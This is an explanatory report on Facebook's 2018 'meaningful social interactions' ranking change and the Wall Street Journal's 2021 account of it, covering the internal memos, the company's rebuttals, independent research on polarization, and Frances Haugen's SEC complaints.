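# The Wall Street Journal's 2021 report on Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking change, and what followed

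## The 2018 ranking change and what the Journal reported about it

Facebook's News Feed is the main scroll of posts that people see when they open the site or app, and an algorithm orders it for each user. In January 2018 Facebook gave that algorithm a new goal, which the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The feed would favour posts likely to get people, especially friends and relatives, to respond to one another. On 15 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz. Drawing on internal memos, the article reported that Facebook's own researchers thought the change was making the platform angrier, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had resisted some of the remedies his staff proposed. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions.

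The article was the third that week in the Journal's Facebook Files series, after one on special treatment for celebrities and one on Instagram and teenagers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) noted the next day that the Journal did not say how it had obtained the documents. The source, Frances Haugen, came forward in early October. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, she had secretly copied the files before leaving Facebook that May, and her lawyers had since filed complaints with the US securities regulator. The lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies, which a consortium of 17 news organisations obtained. Reporters outside the Journal could then work from many of the same memos, and much of what follows comes from them.

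### Why Facebook changed the feed

Zuckerberg publicly explained the change as a matter of well-being. He said research suggested that passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, was not as good for people as interacting with others. He presented the new goal as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, described a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation."

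Inside the company, staff discussed another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares (users passing on other people's posts) had declined through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people write about their own lives, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Staff feared that users would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist recalled in a 2020 memo that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined," though they came to partly blame video and other professional content.

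The two motives are compatible, and one employee gave both in an internal training video. The employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Facebook was anxious to get comments back, which gave it a reason to treat any comment as a success, and it went on to count them roughly that way.

### Points for likes, comments and reshares

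Facebook settled on the new goal in November 2017 and wanted the weights ready by the end of the year. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an October 2021 report for CNN, Metz described an internal note of 21 December 2017 explaining how staff had set the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments to predict how many more original posts people would write in response.

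The survey answers matched the final scale only loosely. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

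On the scale for the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned 5. A comment, message or reshare earned 30 if it was "significant", meaning it had roughly five or more different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz also list an RSVP to an event at 30 points, but Metz lists it at 15. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

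In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a newborn gets 200 likes and nothing else, while a post about a local political quarrel gets 20 likes, 30 angry reactions, 10 reshares without text and 15 significant comments. Before multipliers, the photograph scores 200 and the quarrel post scores 20 + 150 + 50 + 450, or 670. The quarrel post scores more than three times as much with only 75 responses. Two-thirds of its points come from the 15 comments, which count the same whether the commenters are agreeing or trading insults. The post would keep its lead if the responses came from friends and relatives, but if they all came from strangers, the multipliers would reduce its score to 201, about level with 200 likes from friends counted in full.

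The points served first as a measure of success: Facebook could add up the interactions that had taken place and see whether a change to the product had produced more of them. Ranking is a different job, because the system has to order posts before the user has responded to any of them, and so it works from predictions. In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) described the procedure. On average more than 1,000 posts a day are candidates for each user's feed. A light model cuts them to about 500, and larger models then estimate, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

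score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

A final pass varies the types of post so that the user does not see several videos in a row. If the ranking weights matched the 2018 points, a one-in-thirty chance of a significant comment would raise a post's score as much as a like that was certain.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together a formula of this kind from Haugen's documents. His version ends with an adjustment for the user's closeness to the poster. He finds this telling because models trained on people's behaviour would already learn whose posts a user responds to. Adding closeness by hand therefore looks like an attempt to favour friends and family even where that reduced engagement (likes, comments and shares)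 in the short run.

The sum had no upper limit, which made some posts hard to demote. Merrill and Oremus (2021) wrote in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report on the same documents, that an average post scored a few hundred but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook's systems might halve the score of a post they classified as bad, but a post that started at a billion would still be at the top of the feed.

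### The weight of an angry face

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button in February 2016. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* reported that, a year later, Facebook announced it would count all five reactions equally and "a little more than Likes". Merrill and Oremus found that Facebook actually gave each reaction five times the weight of a like.

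Before the 2018 launch, at least one employee asked on an internal message board whether the weighting would fill the feed with controversy, according to a news report that Canal Meio reproduces. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, the employee wrote, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry emojis and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues answered that this could happen.

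In 2018 Facebook lowered all the reactions from five points to four. The next year its data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, low-quality news and toxic political posts. Staff proposed counting several of the reactions as no more than a like, or as nothing. The company dropped a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute because, as one employee put it, "the voice of caution won out" against ranking one emotion above another. In early 2020 Facebook lowered all the reactions to one and a half likes. That September it finally gave them different weights, setting "angry" to zero and "love" to two. (For "sad", Merrill and Oremus give two and the report at Canal Meio gives one.) A planning document from July shows that staff choosing between 0 and 0.5 for "angry" had consulted the communications department on which figure would be easier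 to defend in public.

The Post's headline, which contrasted five points for anger with one for a like, drew two fair objections. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that a reader could easily miss that "love" also earned five points and conclude that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. (The same piece wrongly says the 2018 cut applied only to "angry"; it applied to every reaction.) The Cato Institute pointed out that "angry" was the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, a week's "angry" clicks come to about 2.1 billion points and its "love" clicks to 55 billion.

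Those totals show that anger did not dominate the feed as a whole. But they are weak evidence about political news, where angry reactions were concentrated and where weighting every reaction equally still boosted the worst posts. The "angry" emoji was also never the largest part of a post's score. Even with "angry" set to zero, comments give the quarrel in the example above a score of 520, compared with 200 for the newborn.

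After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, with no loss of activity on the site. The overhaul also changed other signals (single-character comments, for instance, stopped counting), so the change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole effect.

### What the memos recorded

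A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who worked to reduce false and harmful content, argued in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that the company's "posting culture" makes the leaked internal posts easy to misread. The posts also need careful reading because they range from one person's complaint to the results of experiments.

The article opens with a complaint. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material publishers produced was now going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", with 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Videos, self-care articles and animals were struggling. His staff, he wrote, felt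 "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Peretti had an obvious commercial interest, which Hagey and Horwitz acknowledge: BuzzFeed lived on Facebook traffic and had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. (They also disclose that the Journal's owner, News Corp, had a deal to supply news through Facebook.)

Facebook's researchers checked part of what he said. In a memo that November titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", one of them reported that the more negative comments a post linking to BuzzFeed had, the more clicks the link got, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is better evidence than the email because it comes from Facebook's own data and from someone who wasn't trying to regain traffic. But it is still a correlation. People may click on what annoys them under any ranking, and this finding does not separate that habit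 from the effect of the new formula.

Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages. Tests in August 2018 had better results for the company. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to a more positive research note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, with gains in interactions, daily users and revenue. The note also lists a gain in time spent looking at the News Feed, which is hard to reconcile with the fall the Journal reported, unless people spent more time on the feed but less on Facebook overall.

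The memos also recorded benefits for users. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. The gains varied by country. By April 2018 the new ranking was reducing daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a blend of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries.

The data scientists put most of the blame on reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote. Facebook was well placed to measure how common such material is among reshared posts. The finding means that a formula giving extra weight to reshares will spread more of this material along with other reshared posts. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how much more of it the new formula spread than the old one.

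The best-known document is an April 2019 report in which two Facebook researchers described what political parties in Europe had told them. Gizmodo later published it, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists it as "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change". Parties complained that engagement with positive and policy posts had collapsed, and some said they had changed their policy positions to suit the platform. Parties in Spain had learnt that "harsh attacks on their opponents net the highest engagement." One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm." The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

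All of this is testimony. The 80% is one unnamed team's estimate of its own output, and people who publish attacks have some reason to blame an algorithm for them. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, provided an outside check for Poland by examining the parties' public posts for The Washington Post, in a report that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. He found that negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before, which fits the complaint. The parties' own behaviour fits it less well. The opposition Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski could count only official pages, and much of the political argument in Poland happens elsewhere.

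Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for Poland's far-right Confederation, also called Facebook's algorithm a "hate algorithm", even though the Confederation did well on the platform. "I think we are good with emotional messages," he said.

Hagey and Horwitz also cite the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence, which found that the share of insults and threats on public pages about politics in Spain rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in the autumn of 2017. The count starts before the ranking change, and the separatist conflict would have made people angrier even without it. Not everyone in politics thought the change favoured the extremes. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told the reporters that "healthy" was a cover word for showing people less conservative video.

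### The proposed fixes

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Harmful posts could go viral, he wrote, "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects." The idea is attractive because it limits posts based on how far they have spread from the original poster, so nobody has to decide whether a given post is false or hateful.

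Integrity staff later turned to a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which moved a post up in a user's feed if the models predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A post might thus appear higher in a user's feed because it was likely to start an argument among their friends. Early tests on civic and health posts showed that weakening downstream MSI reduced the spread of false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook made the change for those two subjects. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published the launch note, "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

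The integrity team wanted to go further. Anna Stepanov, who led a group working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals and described the meeting to colleagues in an April 2020 memo. One would have extended the downstream change beyond civic and health posts, and beyond a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. She added that he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

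This memo is the main support for the claim that Zuckerberg resisted fixes. It is a second-hand account, but Stepanov had attended the meeting and was writing for colleagues who had to act on what she reported. According to the memo, the wider change could go ahead only if it did not noticeably reduce interactions. In the words quoted, Stepanov does not say how large a loss would count as "material". The condition was awkward for her team because staff who doubted that MSI measured anything meaningful now had to show that their fix would not noticeably reduce it.

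About sixteen months later, in August 2021, a few weeks before the Journal's article, Facebook announced that it was "gradually expanding some tests" that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Hagey and Horwitz call this similar to the fix Zuckerberg had turned down. It was narrower because it applied only to politics, but it may also have been broader, since the wording covers a user's own predicted comments and shares as well as those further down the chain. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of ranking the feed, told the reporters that the company had come to think the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

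## Facebook's rebuttals and what independent research shows

Over the next three weeks, Facebook's public statements mostly answered a broader charge than the one in the memos. The memos make two claims about the 2018 ranking: that it changed which posts people saw, and that political parties and publishers changed what they posted in response. Critics added that the ranking made users more polarized, meaning further apart in their politics or more hostile to the other side. (Researchers call this hostility "affective polarization".) Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a feed could show more arguments without changing its readers' opinions, and a party could post more attacks because it wrongly believes the algorithm favors them.

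### The company's replies

In the Journal's article of 15 September 2021, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. He added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His response addresses only polarization, and only an extreme version of the claim about it. Partisan divisions could predate Facebook and still have grown faster because of it.

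Lars Backstrom, interviewed for the same article, came closer to the memos' account and nearly conceded that publishers and political parties had adapted to the algorithm. He told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting objectionable material and that people were bound to find some ways of exploiting this one. The integrity team's job, he said, was to find those ways.

Three days later Nick Clegg, the vice president of global affairs, responded to the whole series in a post titled *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He called it "just plain false" that Facebook ignores inconvenient research, and accused the paper of "cherry-picking selective quotes." His examples were vaccine misinformation and the well-being of teenagers. He listed "algorithmic distribution" among the subjects of the series but never discussed the MSI memos, so he answered none of the three claims. Clegg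 also wrote that some of the ideas researchers raise have trade-offs that make them not worth adopting, which bears on the fixes that Zuckerberg turned down. The principle is reasonable, but the trade-off in Stepanov's memo was a loss of MSI, and Clegg did not explain why that loss should have concerned Facebook more than the spread of false content.

In a memo to staff on 1 October, which Fortune (2021) quoted, Clegg denied that Facebook or social media generally was "the primary cause of polarization," but his wording left open the possibility that they contributed to it.

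Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, gave the company's fullest answer on the ranking change when the CBS programme 60 Minutes interviewed Haugen on 3 October. In her statement, published in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, she said that the change favoured posts that inspire conversation between family and friends and meant "deprioritizing public content." Researchers can check that claim against what people saw. She also said that polarization had grown in the United States for decades and was decreasing in other countries where Facebook use had risen. The comparison between countries is a better argument than the one about dates, because it counts against the idea that Facebook divides every society it enters. But it concerns Facebook as a whole over many years, and a change of weights in 2018 could have made things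 worse in some places without reversing any country's long trend. She did not address the parties' complaints.

Zuckerberg wrote his own post on the evening of 5 October, hours after Haugen testified to the Senate. *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does* (McGregor, 2021) reported that he called it "just not true" that the company put profit before well-being, and said he knew of no technology company that set out to make people angry. In the same post, he cited the MSI change as evidence of good faith because it had been expected to reduce the time people spent on the site. These arguments are all about motive, and a company may not want to make people angry but still rank posts by a measure that anger raises.

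The same day, Pietsch questioned Haugen's standing, saying she had worked at the company for under two years, had no direct reports and had attended no meetings with top executives. Those facts might lower the value of Haugen's opinions, but they have little bearing on memos that other employees wrote.

### What people saw

Pietsch was right that the change pushed down public content. Hagey and Horwitz cite data from the firm Comscore showing that traffic fell 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local forum site Topix in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how three large ranking changes, in 2016, 2018 and 2021, affected users' feeds. The 2018 change altered the composition of feeds most, broadly by demoting posts from pages, the public profiles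 that publishers, parties and businesses run. Political content probably survived because people argue about it, and arguments counted as meaningful interactions. Facebook and its critics could both be right, since people may have seen fewer public posts, and the posts they did see may have been more contentious.

Early outside data looked bad for Facebook but could not show that the ranking change was the cause. In March 2019, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* reported NewsWhip tracking data showing that engagement with news in the first months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. "Angry" was the top reaction to political stories, and many of the most shared and most discussed stories were frightening or divisive. The most shared was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. But Nieman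 Lab acknowledged that such stories might have done as well under the old ranking, and reaction counts do not measure how often Facebook displayed a post.

*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) tracked reactions, comments and shares on the pages of over a thousand local US parties. *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (Kissell, 2022) gives the share totals for January to June of 2018 and 2019. In the 2018 period, users shared Democratic parties' posts 222,297 times and Republican parties' posts 150,862 times. In the 2019 period, they shared Democratic posts 800,659 times and Republican posts 1,684,586 times, although the Democrats posted more often. A model that detects breaks in a trend put the shift in the autumn of 2018. The researchers found no such jump on Twitter, according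 to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

Meta, as Facebook's parent company was by then called, described the finding as "implausible." It said MSI had reduced the amount of public content such as parties' posts, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The claim about public content fits the totals poorly, since shares of the Democrats' posts more than tripled and shares of the Republicans' rose elevenfold. The election explanation is stronger, because the Democrats were still ahead during the new ranking's first six months and the change came around the midterm elections. Twitter showed no such jump, which makes the elections a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because the two sites have different users. Reuning himself said that nobody could tell what had caused the change without the algorithm.

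In June 2018, senior Republicans, including party chair Ronna McDaniel and House majority leader Kevin McCarthy, met Facebook executives to complain about the algorithm changes. Brad Parscale, who was there, recalled the executives saying the changes were meant to counter misinformation, though Zuckerberg had given the public a different reason.

Two groups of researchers have used a much larger source, a dataset Facebook released to academics with random noise added to protect users' privacy. It records how often users saw, clicked and shared each widely shared web link, with American users divided into five groups from most liberal to most conservative.

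Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, followed 1,231 news sites in this dataset from 2017 to 2020. Engagement fell until the end of 2017, then rose until early 2020, which matches the purpose of the 2018 change. Around the turning point, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened moderately, and the share of clicks going to low-quality sites dipped suddenly, then rose again. Users at the political extremes were more likely than moderates to comment on a news post they saw, or to mark it "angry", while the tendency to share was more even across the political spectrum. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a formula that weights comments heavily gives more influence to the tastes of users at the extremes. Their comments push a post up, more people see it, and some of those people comment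 too.

Fraxanet and colleagues found that after the first widening, the gap between liberals and conservatives gradually narrowed until early 2020, while MSI was still in force. Then, around the time Facebook reduced the weight of reshares, engagement fell, but the gap widened sharply and low-quality news gained. If heavier engagement weights fully explained the first widening, lighter ones should have narrowed the gap. They note that comments kept their high weight and so may have counted for relatively more. The Covid-19 pandemic also began that spring. Fraxanet and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the ranking caused either widening.

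Callum Shaw, an economist at the London School of Economics, does claim a causal effect. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* treats the January 2018 change as a natural experiment, using 811,104 articles from the 35 most popular news outlets between January 2017 and January 2019. The paper measures homophily, the degree to which a shared article reaches people with politics like the sharer's. Facebook had given less weight to interactions between strangers, so homophily should have risen. Shaw took the articles each political group shared in one month and looked at which groups saw them in the next, because within a single month views cause shares as well as the reverse. Homophily roughly doubled at the time of the change and stayed higher.

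Outlets above a certain level of reliability then lost about a fifth of their shares per article, while most of those below it gained about a fifth. The two groups had moved in parallel beforehand. They did not diverge in the same way in web traffic or Google searches, which suggests that the cause lay within Facebook. Users also became more likely to share articles from their own side when they saw them, even though the news in their feeds matched their politics slightly less than before. Shaw attributes this to people sharing partisan material more freely when they expect a friendly audience.

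Shaw estimates that doubling homophily raises the advantage of unreliable outlets by about a third and partisan sharing by nearly two-fifths. The effect on the divisiveness of shared articles is under 4%, and Shaw advises caution about that estimate because a language model rated the headlines.

"Unreliable" is a strong word for what Shaw measured, because the scores come mainly from a 2017 survey of how far Americans trusted each outlet, and the dividing line falls at about the level of USA Today. The three outlets with the lowest scores, at around the level of Breitbart, lost engagement. Shaw attributes that to a separate update, also in January 2018, which favoured sources that users said they trusted. The MSI change also raised the value of comments and reshares, cut publishers' own posts and favoured closer connections all at once, so a before-and-after comparison cannot easily attribute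 the result to homophily alone. The study therefore provides evidence that the change as a whole helped less trusted outlets, but weaker evidence that echo chambers were the reason. It remains the best outside evidence that the ranking change affected which news spread.

### What parties and publishers posted

There is much less independent evidence on this point. Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on Central and Eastern Europe at the Wilson Center in Washington, told Hagey and Horwitz that many parties in the region had complained to her too. They found it harder to reach supporters through their pages, which gave them a reason to write posts that drew comments and shares, often by provoking anger. Her account confirms that the complaints were widespread, but not that the parties had understood the algorithm correctly. Batorski's mixed findings on Poland, described above, are the closest thing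 to a test of what parties did. Reuning and colleagues counted responses to posts but did not measure tone.

Batorski has since helped produce the main evidence on the other side, this time about publishers. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) analysed just over six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain, from January 2020 to April 2024. They trained software to label each post as political or not and as negative or not. Only about 12.6% were negative, and political posts were no more negative than the rest. Negative posts drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts. Among political posts, negative ones drew 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments. Shares did not differ significantly overall.

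This result is surprising if the memos were right that Facebook rewarded harshness. The effect of negativity also varied widely between outlets, so evidence from only a few may not generalise. The data begin two years after the ranking change, so they cannot show whether it had made publishers more negative. By September 2020 Facebook had stopped giving any weight to the angry reaction, and it then began to show less news. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) found in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* that reactions to posts by 40 US news organisations fell by about 78% over those years, a far larger shift than the one in 2018, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Most of the six-country data therefore come from a period when Facebook no longer ranked news as it had in 2018 and 2019.

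The study's "negative" label is also broader than the attacks the parties had described to Facebook. It covers a report of a fatal train crash as well as an attack on a political opponent. The study pools all reactions, so a fall in likes could hide a rise in "angry" reactions, and its sample includes no political parties.

### Whether people became more polarized

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) directly examines how the 2018 change affected attitudes. In its mathematical model, an algorithm promotes content that users engage with, which leads them to engage with it more, so misinformation and polarization grow together. Using survey data from Italy and the United States, the paper concludes that the MSI change contributed to more extreme views and more hostility between partisans. Italy held a general election in March 2018 and the United States held its midterms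 that November, so the effects of the ranking change are hard to separate from those of the campaigns in both countries. Germano and Gómez also co-wrote the study of 1,231 news sites, so the two papers' accounts of a feedback loop are not independent.

Experiments can separate the effects of the feed from those of campaigns by changing the feed for some people and not others at the same time. Academics working with Meta did this around the 2020 US election and published the first four papers in July 2023. In one experiment, with more than 20,000 Facebook users according to Columbia Journalism Review, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. In another they removed reshares, and in a third they reduced posts from like-minded sources.

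The experiments changed people's feeds a great deal. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the ranked feed contained less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed, but also less moderate content and more from politically aligned sources. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) likewise reports that the chronological feed showed more content from moderate friends. Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher outside the project, took this as strong evidence that on politics "the algorithm is biased towards the extremes." Removing reshares cut the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, which supports what Facebook's data scientists had written about reshares. Yet after three months, none of the three experiments had notably affected political attitudes, according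 to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

Clegg welcomed the papers for Meta, writing that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarization or have "meaningful effects" on political attitudes. The campaign group Free Press accused the company of misrepresenting the findings, because Meta had let researchers see data from only a narrow period.

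The length of the experiments limits what they can show. Participants had already used Facebook for years, and three months without a ranked feed might not undo any effects of that use. The experiments also took place during a presidential election, when participants were seeing political content from many other sources.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst raised a different objection in 2024. As Courthouse News reported, they found that the chronological-feed experiment had coincided with a temporary change to Facebook's news algorithm, one of the emergency measures around the election. The comparison group therefore saw a ranked feed with less untrustworthy news than usual. This mostly undermines the finding that ranking filtered out such news. The experiment may also have understated the normal ranking's effect on attitudes, but the size of any understatement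 is unknown.

A chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for the old ranking. Switching to it removed the rewards for comments and reshares but also brought in more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. None of these experiments could test the parties' complaint either. Nearly everyone in the audience still had the ordinary ranked feed, so the people writing posts had no reason to write differently. Clegg's reading is fair for a few individuals switching feeds for three months, but it does not extend to Facebook changing the feed for everybody, as it did in 2018.

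Research on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that a more targeted change can affect attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in volunteers' feeds. Over ten days, this shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. People who saw less of this material also reported about five points less anger while using the feed, and those who saw more reported about five points more. The effect on anger had faded by the end of the experiment.

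Milli and colleagues (2025) audited the algorithm of Twitter (now X) by comparing the posts it chose for users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. This supports the suspicion that ranking by engagement favours hostility. However, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, and that moving them up or down in the feed made no significant difference to how often people reshared or liked posts. Neither study can establish how Facebook's formula behaved, because X has different users and ranking weights, and much less of its traffic is between friends and relatives.

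## The complaint to the securities regulator and the investors' lawsuit

Frances Haugen's lawyers took her documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors. They argued that what Facebook told shareholders about the 2018 ranking change contradicted its own research. This argument did not require them to prove that the change had polarized anyone.

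### Haugen and her documents

Haugen was 37 when she came forward. She has a degree in computer engineering and a master's from Harvard Business School. She had worked at Google and Pinterest before joining Facebook in 2019. According to Fortune, she asked to work on misinformation because she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories. She became a product manager in the civic integrity unit, which Facebook dissolved after the 2020 election. Haugen said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest what was needed.

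Before leaving Facebook in May 2021, Frances Haugen photographed internal documents with her phone, and she gave the images to the SEC that summer. New America's *Meta's Missteps* puts the total at about 20,000 screenshots. On 3 October she revealed her name in an interview on 60 Minutes. The next day the programme published eight of her SEC complaints, which it had obtained from a source in Congress. Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers, had filed the complaints, according to Hendrix's *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (2021).

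Each complaint consists of a letter and the documents it quotes from, most of which remain unpublished. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, warns that the public sees only passages that contradict Facebook's statements, and that dissenting views inside the company are probably missing. A 2019 memo called "What is Collateral damage?" shows how much omitted text can matter. CNN (2021) quoted it as saying that Facebook "will be actively (if not necessarily consciously) promoting" harmful activity. In the longer passage that Kissane reproduces, the sentence begins with the condition that the integrity team "takes a hands-off stance". The memo was therefore a warning against inaction. But the same passage also states unconditionally that there was "compelling evidence" that optimizing for engagement helped such speech to flourish.

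### What a whistleblower complaint can achieve

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower procedure in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. As Just Security's *SEC Complaints* explains, an insider gives the SEC new information about wrongdoing at a publicly traded company. The SEC must review the information but decides whether to investigate, and it may pass the material to the Justice Department or state attorneys general. The whistleblower can receive a financial award if a successful case follows, and the act forbids the company to retaliate.

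The SEC does not regulate what a feed contains or how it ranks posts, but securities law bars Facebook from misleading investors about anything "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. The SEC had already sued Facebook on this basis in 2019 over how it disclosed the misuse of user data. A researcher had improperly passed the data of millions of users to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of the violation in 2015 but did not publicly acknowledge it until March 2018 (SEC, 2019).

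The main securities anti-fraud rule forbids untrue and misleading statements, but a company may leave something out if the omission does not make its other statements misleading. The complaints therefore had to match each internal finding with something Facebook had said. Haugen's lawyer John Tye described a broader duty when he told CBS News that a public company must "not lie to its investors or even withhold material information."

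### The complaint about MSI

The MSI complaint quotes Facebook telling investors, the press and Congress that the 2018 change would "put friends and family at the core" of the feed and improve users' well-being. In investor documents from 2021, Facebook also said that it had made the change partly "to try to minimize the amount of divisive content that people see," and that it had reduced clickbait headlines and misleading links. It promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

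The complaint contrasts these statements with the European parties' protests and the finding that links with more negative comments got more clicks. It also quotes staff who wrote that MSI was leading content producers "to post more divisive and sensationalist content" to gain distribution, and that moving away from MSI would "positively impact metrics for misinformation and hate." Other documents described communications and public policy teams blocking changes that might "harm powerful political actors."

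The conflict is greatest over divisive content, because Facebook told investors the change was meant to reduce it, while some of its staff thought the change was encouraging it. But "to try to minimize" describes an aim, which Facebook could have sincerely held and failed to achieve. The claim about clickbait headlines is easier to test, but none of the findings Just Security lists is about such headlines.

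The complaint also cites a projection by Facebook's staff that misinformation would fall by 30 to 50% after a change the company declined to make. Just Security describes that change as "removing the MSI model." This could mean abandoning MSI altogether or removing a system that predicts a single kind of response, which engineers also call a "model." The fix that staff took to Zuckerberg in 2020 would have weakened one such prediction, downstream MSI. The projection can't be treated as a forecast for all of Facebook because the subjects and countries it covered are unknown. It was also an estimate, unlike the measured results of the tests on civic and health posts.

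Sherry (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes*, identifies two reasons in the complaints why investors would care about the harm. If the harm became public, people might use the platforms less, which would reduce advertising revenue. Some investors would also not want to own shares in a company they knew was facilitating such harm.

Facebook's 2019 research note credited the MSI change with more daily users and more revenue, so shareholders had been gaining from the ranking and stood to lose from its exposure. This doesn't defeat the complaint's financial argument, because profits that depend on the public not knowing something are less secure than they look. But the argument depends on users or advertisers leaving once they knew.

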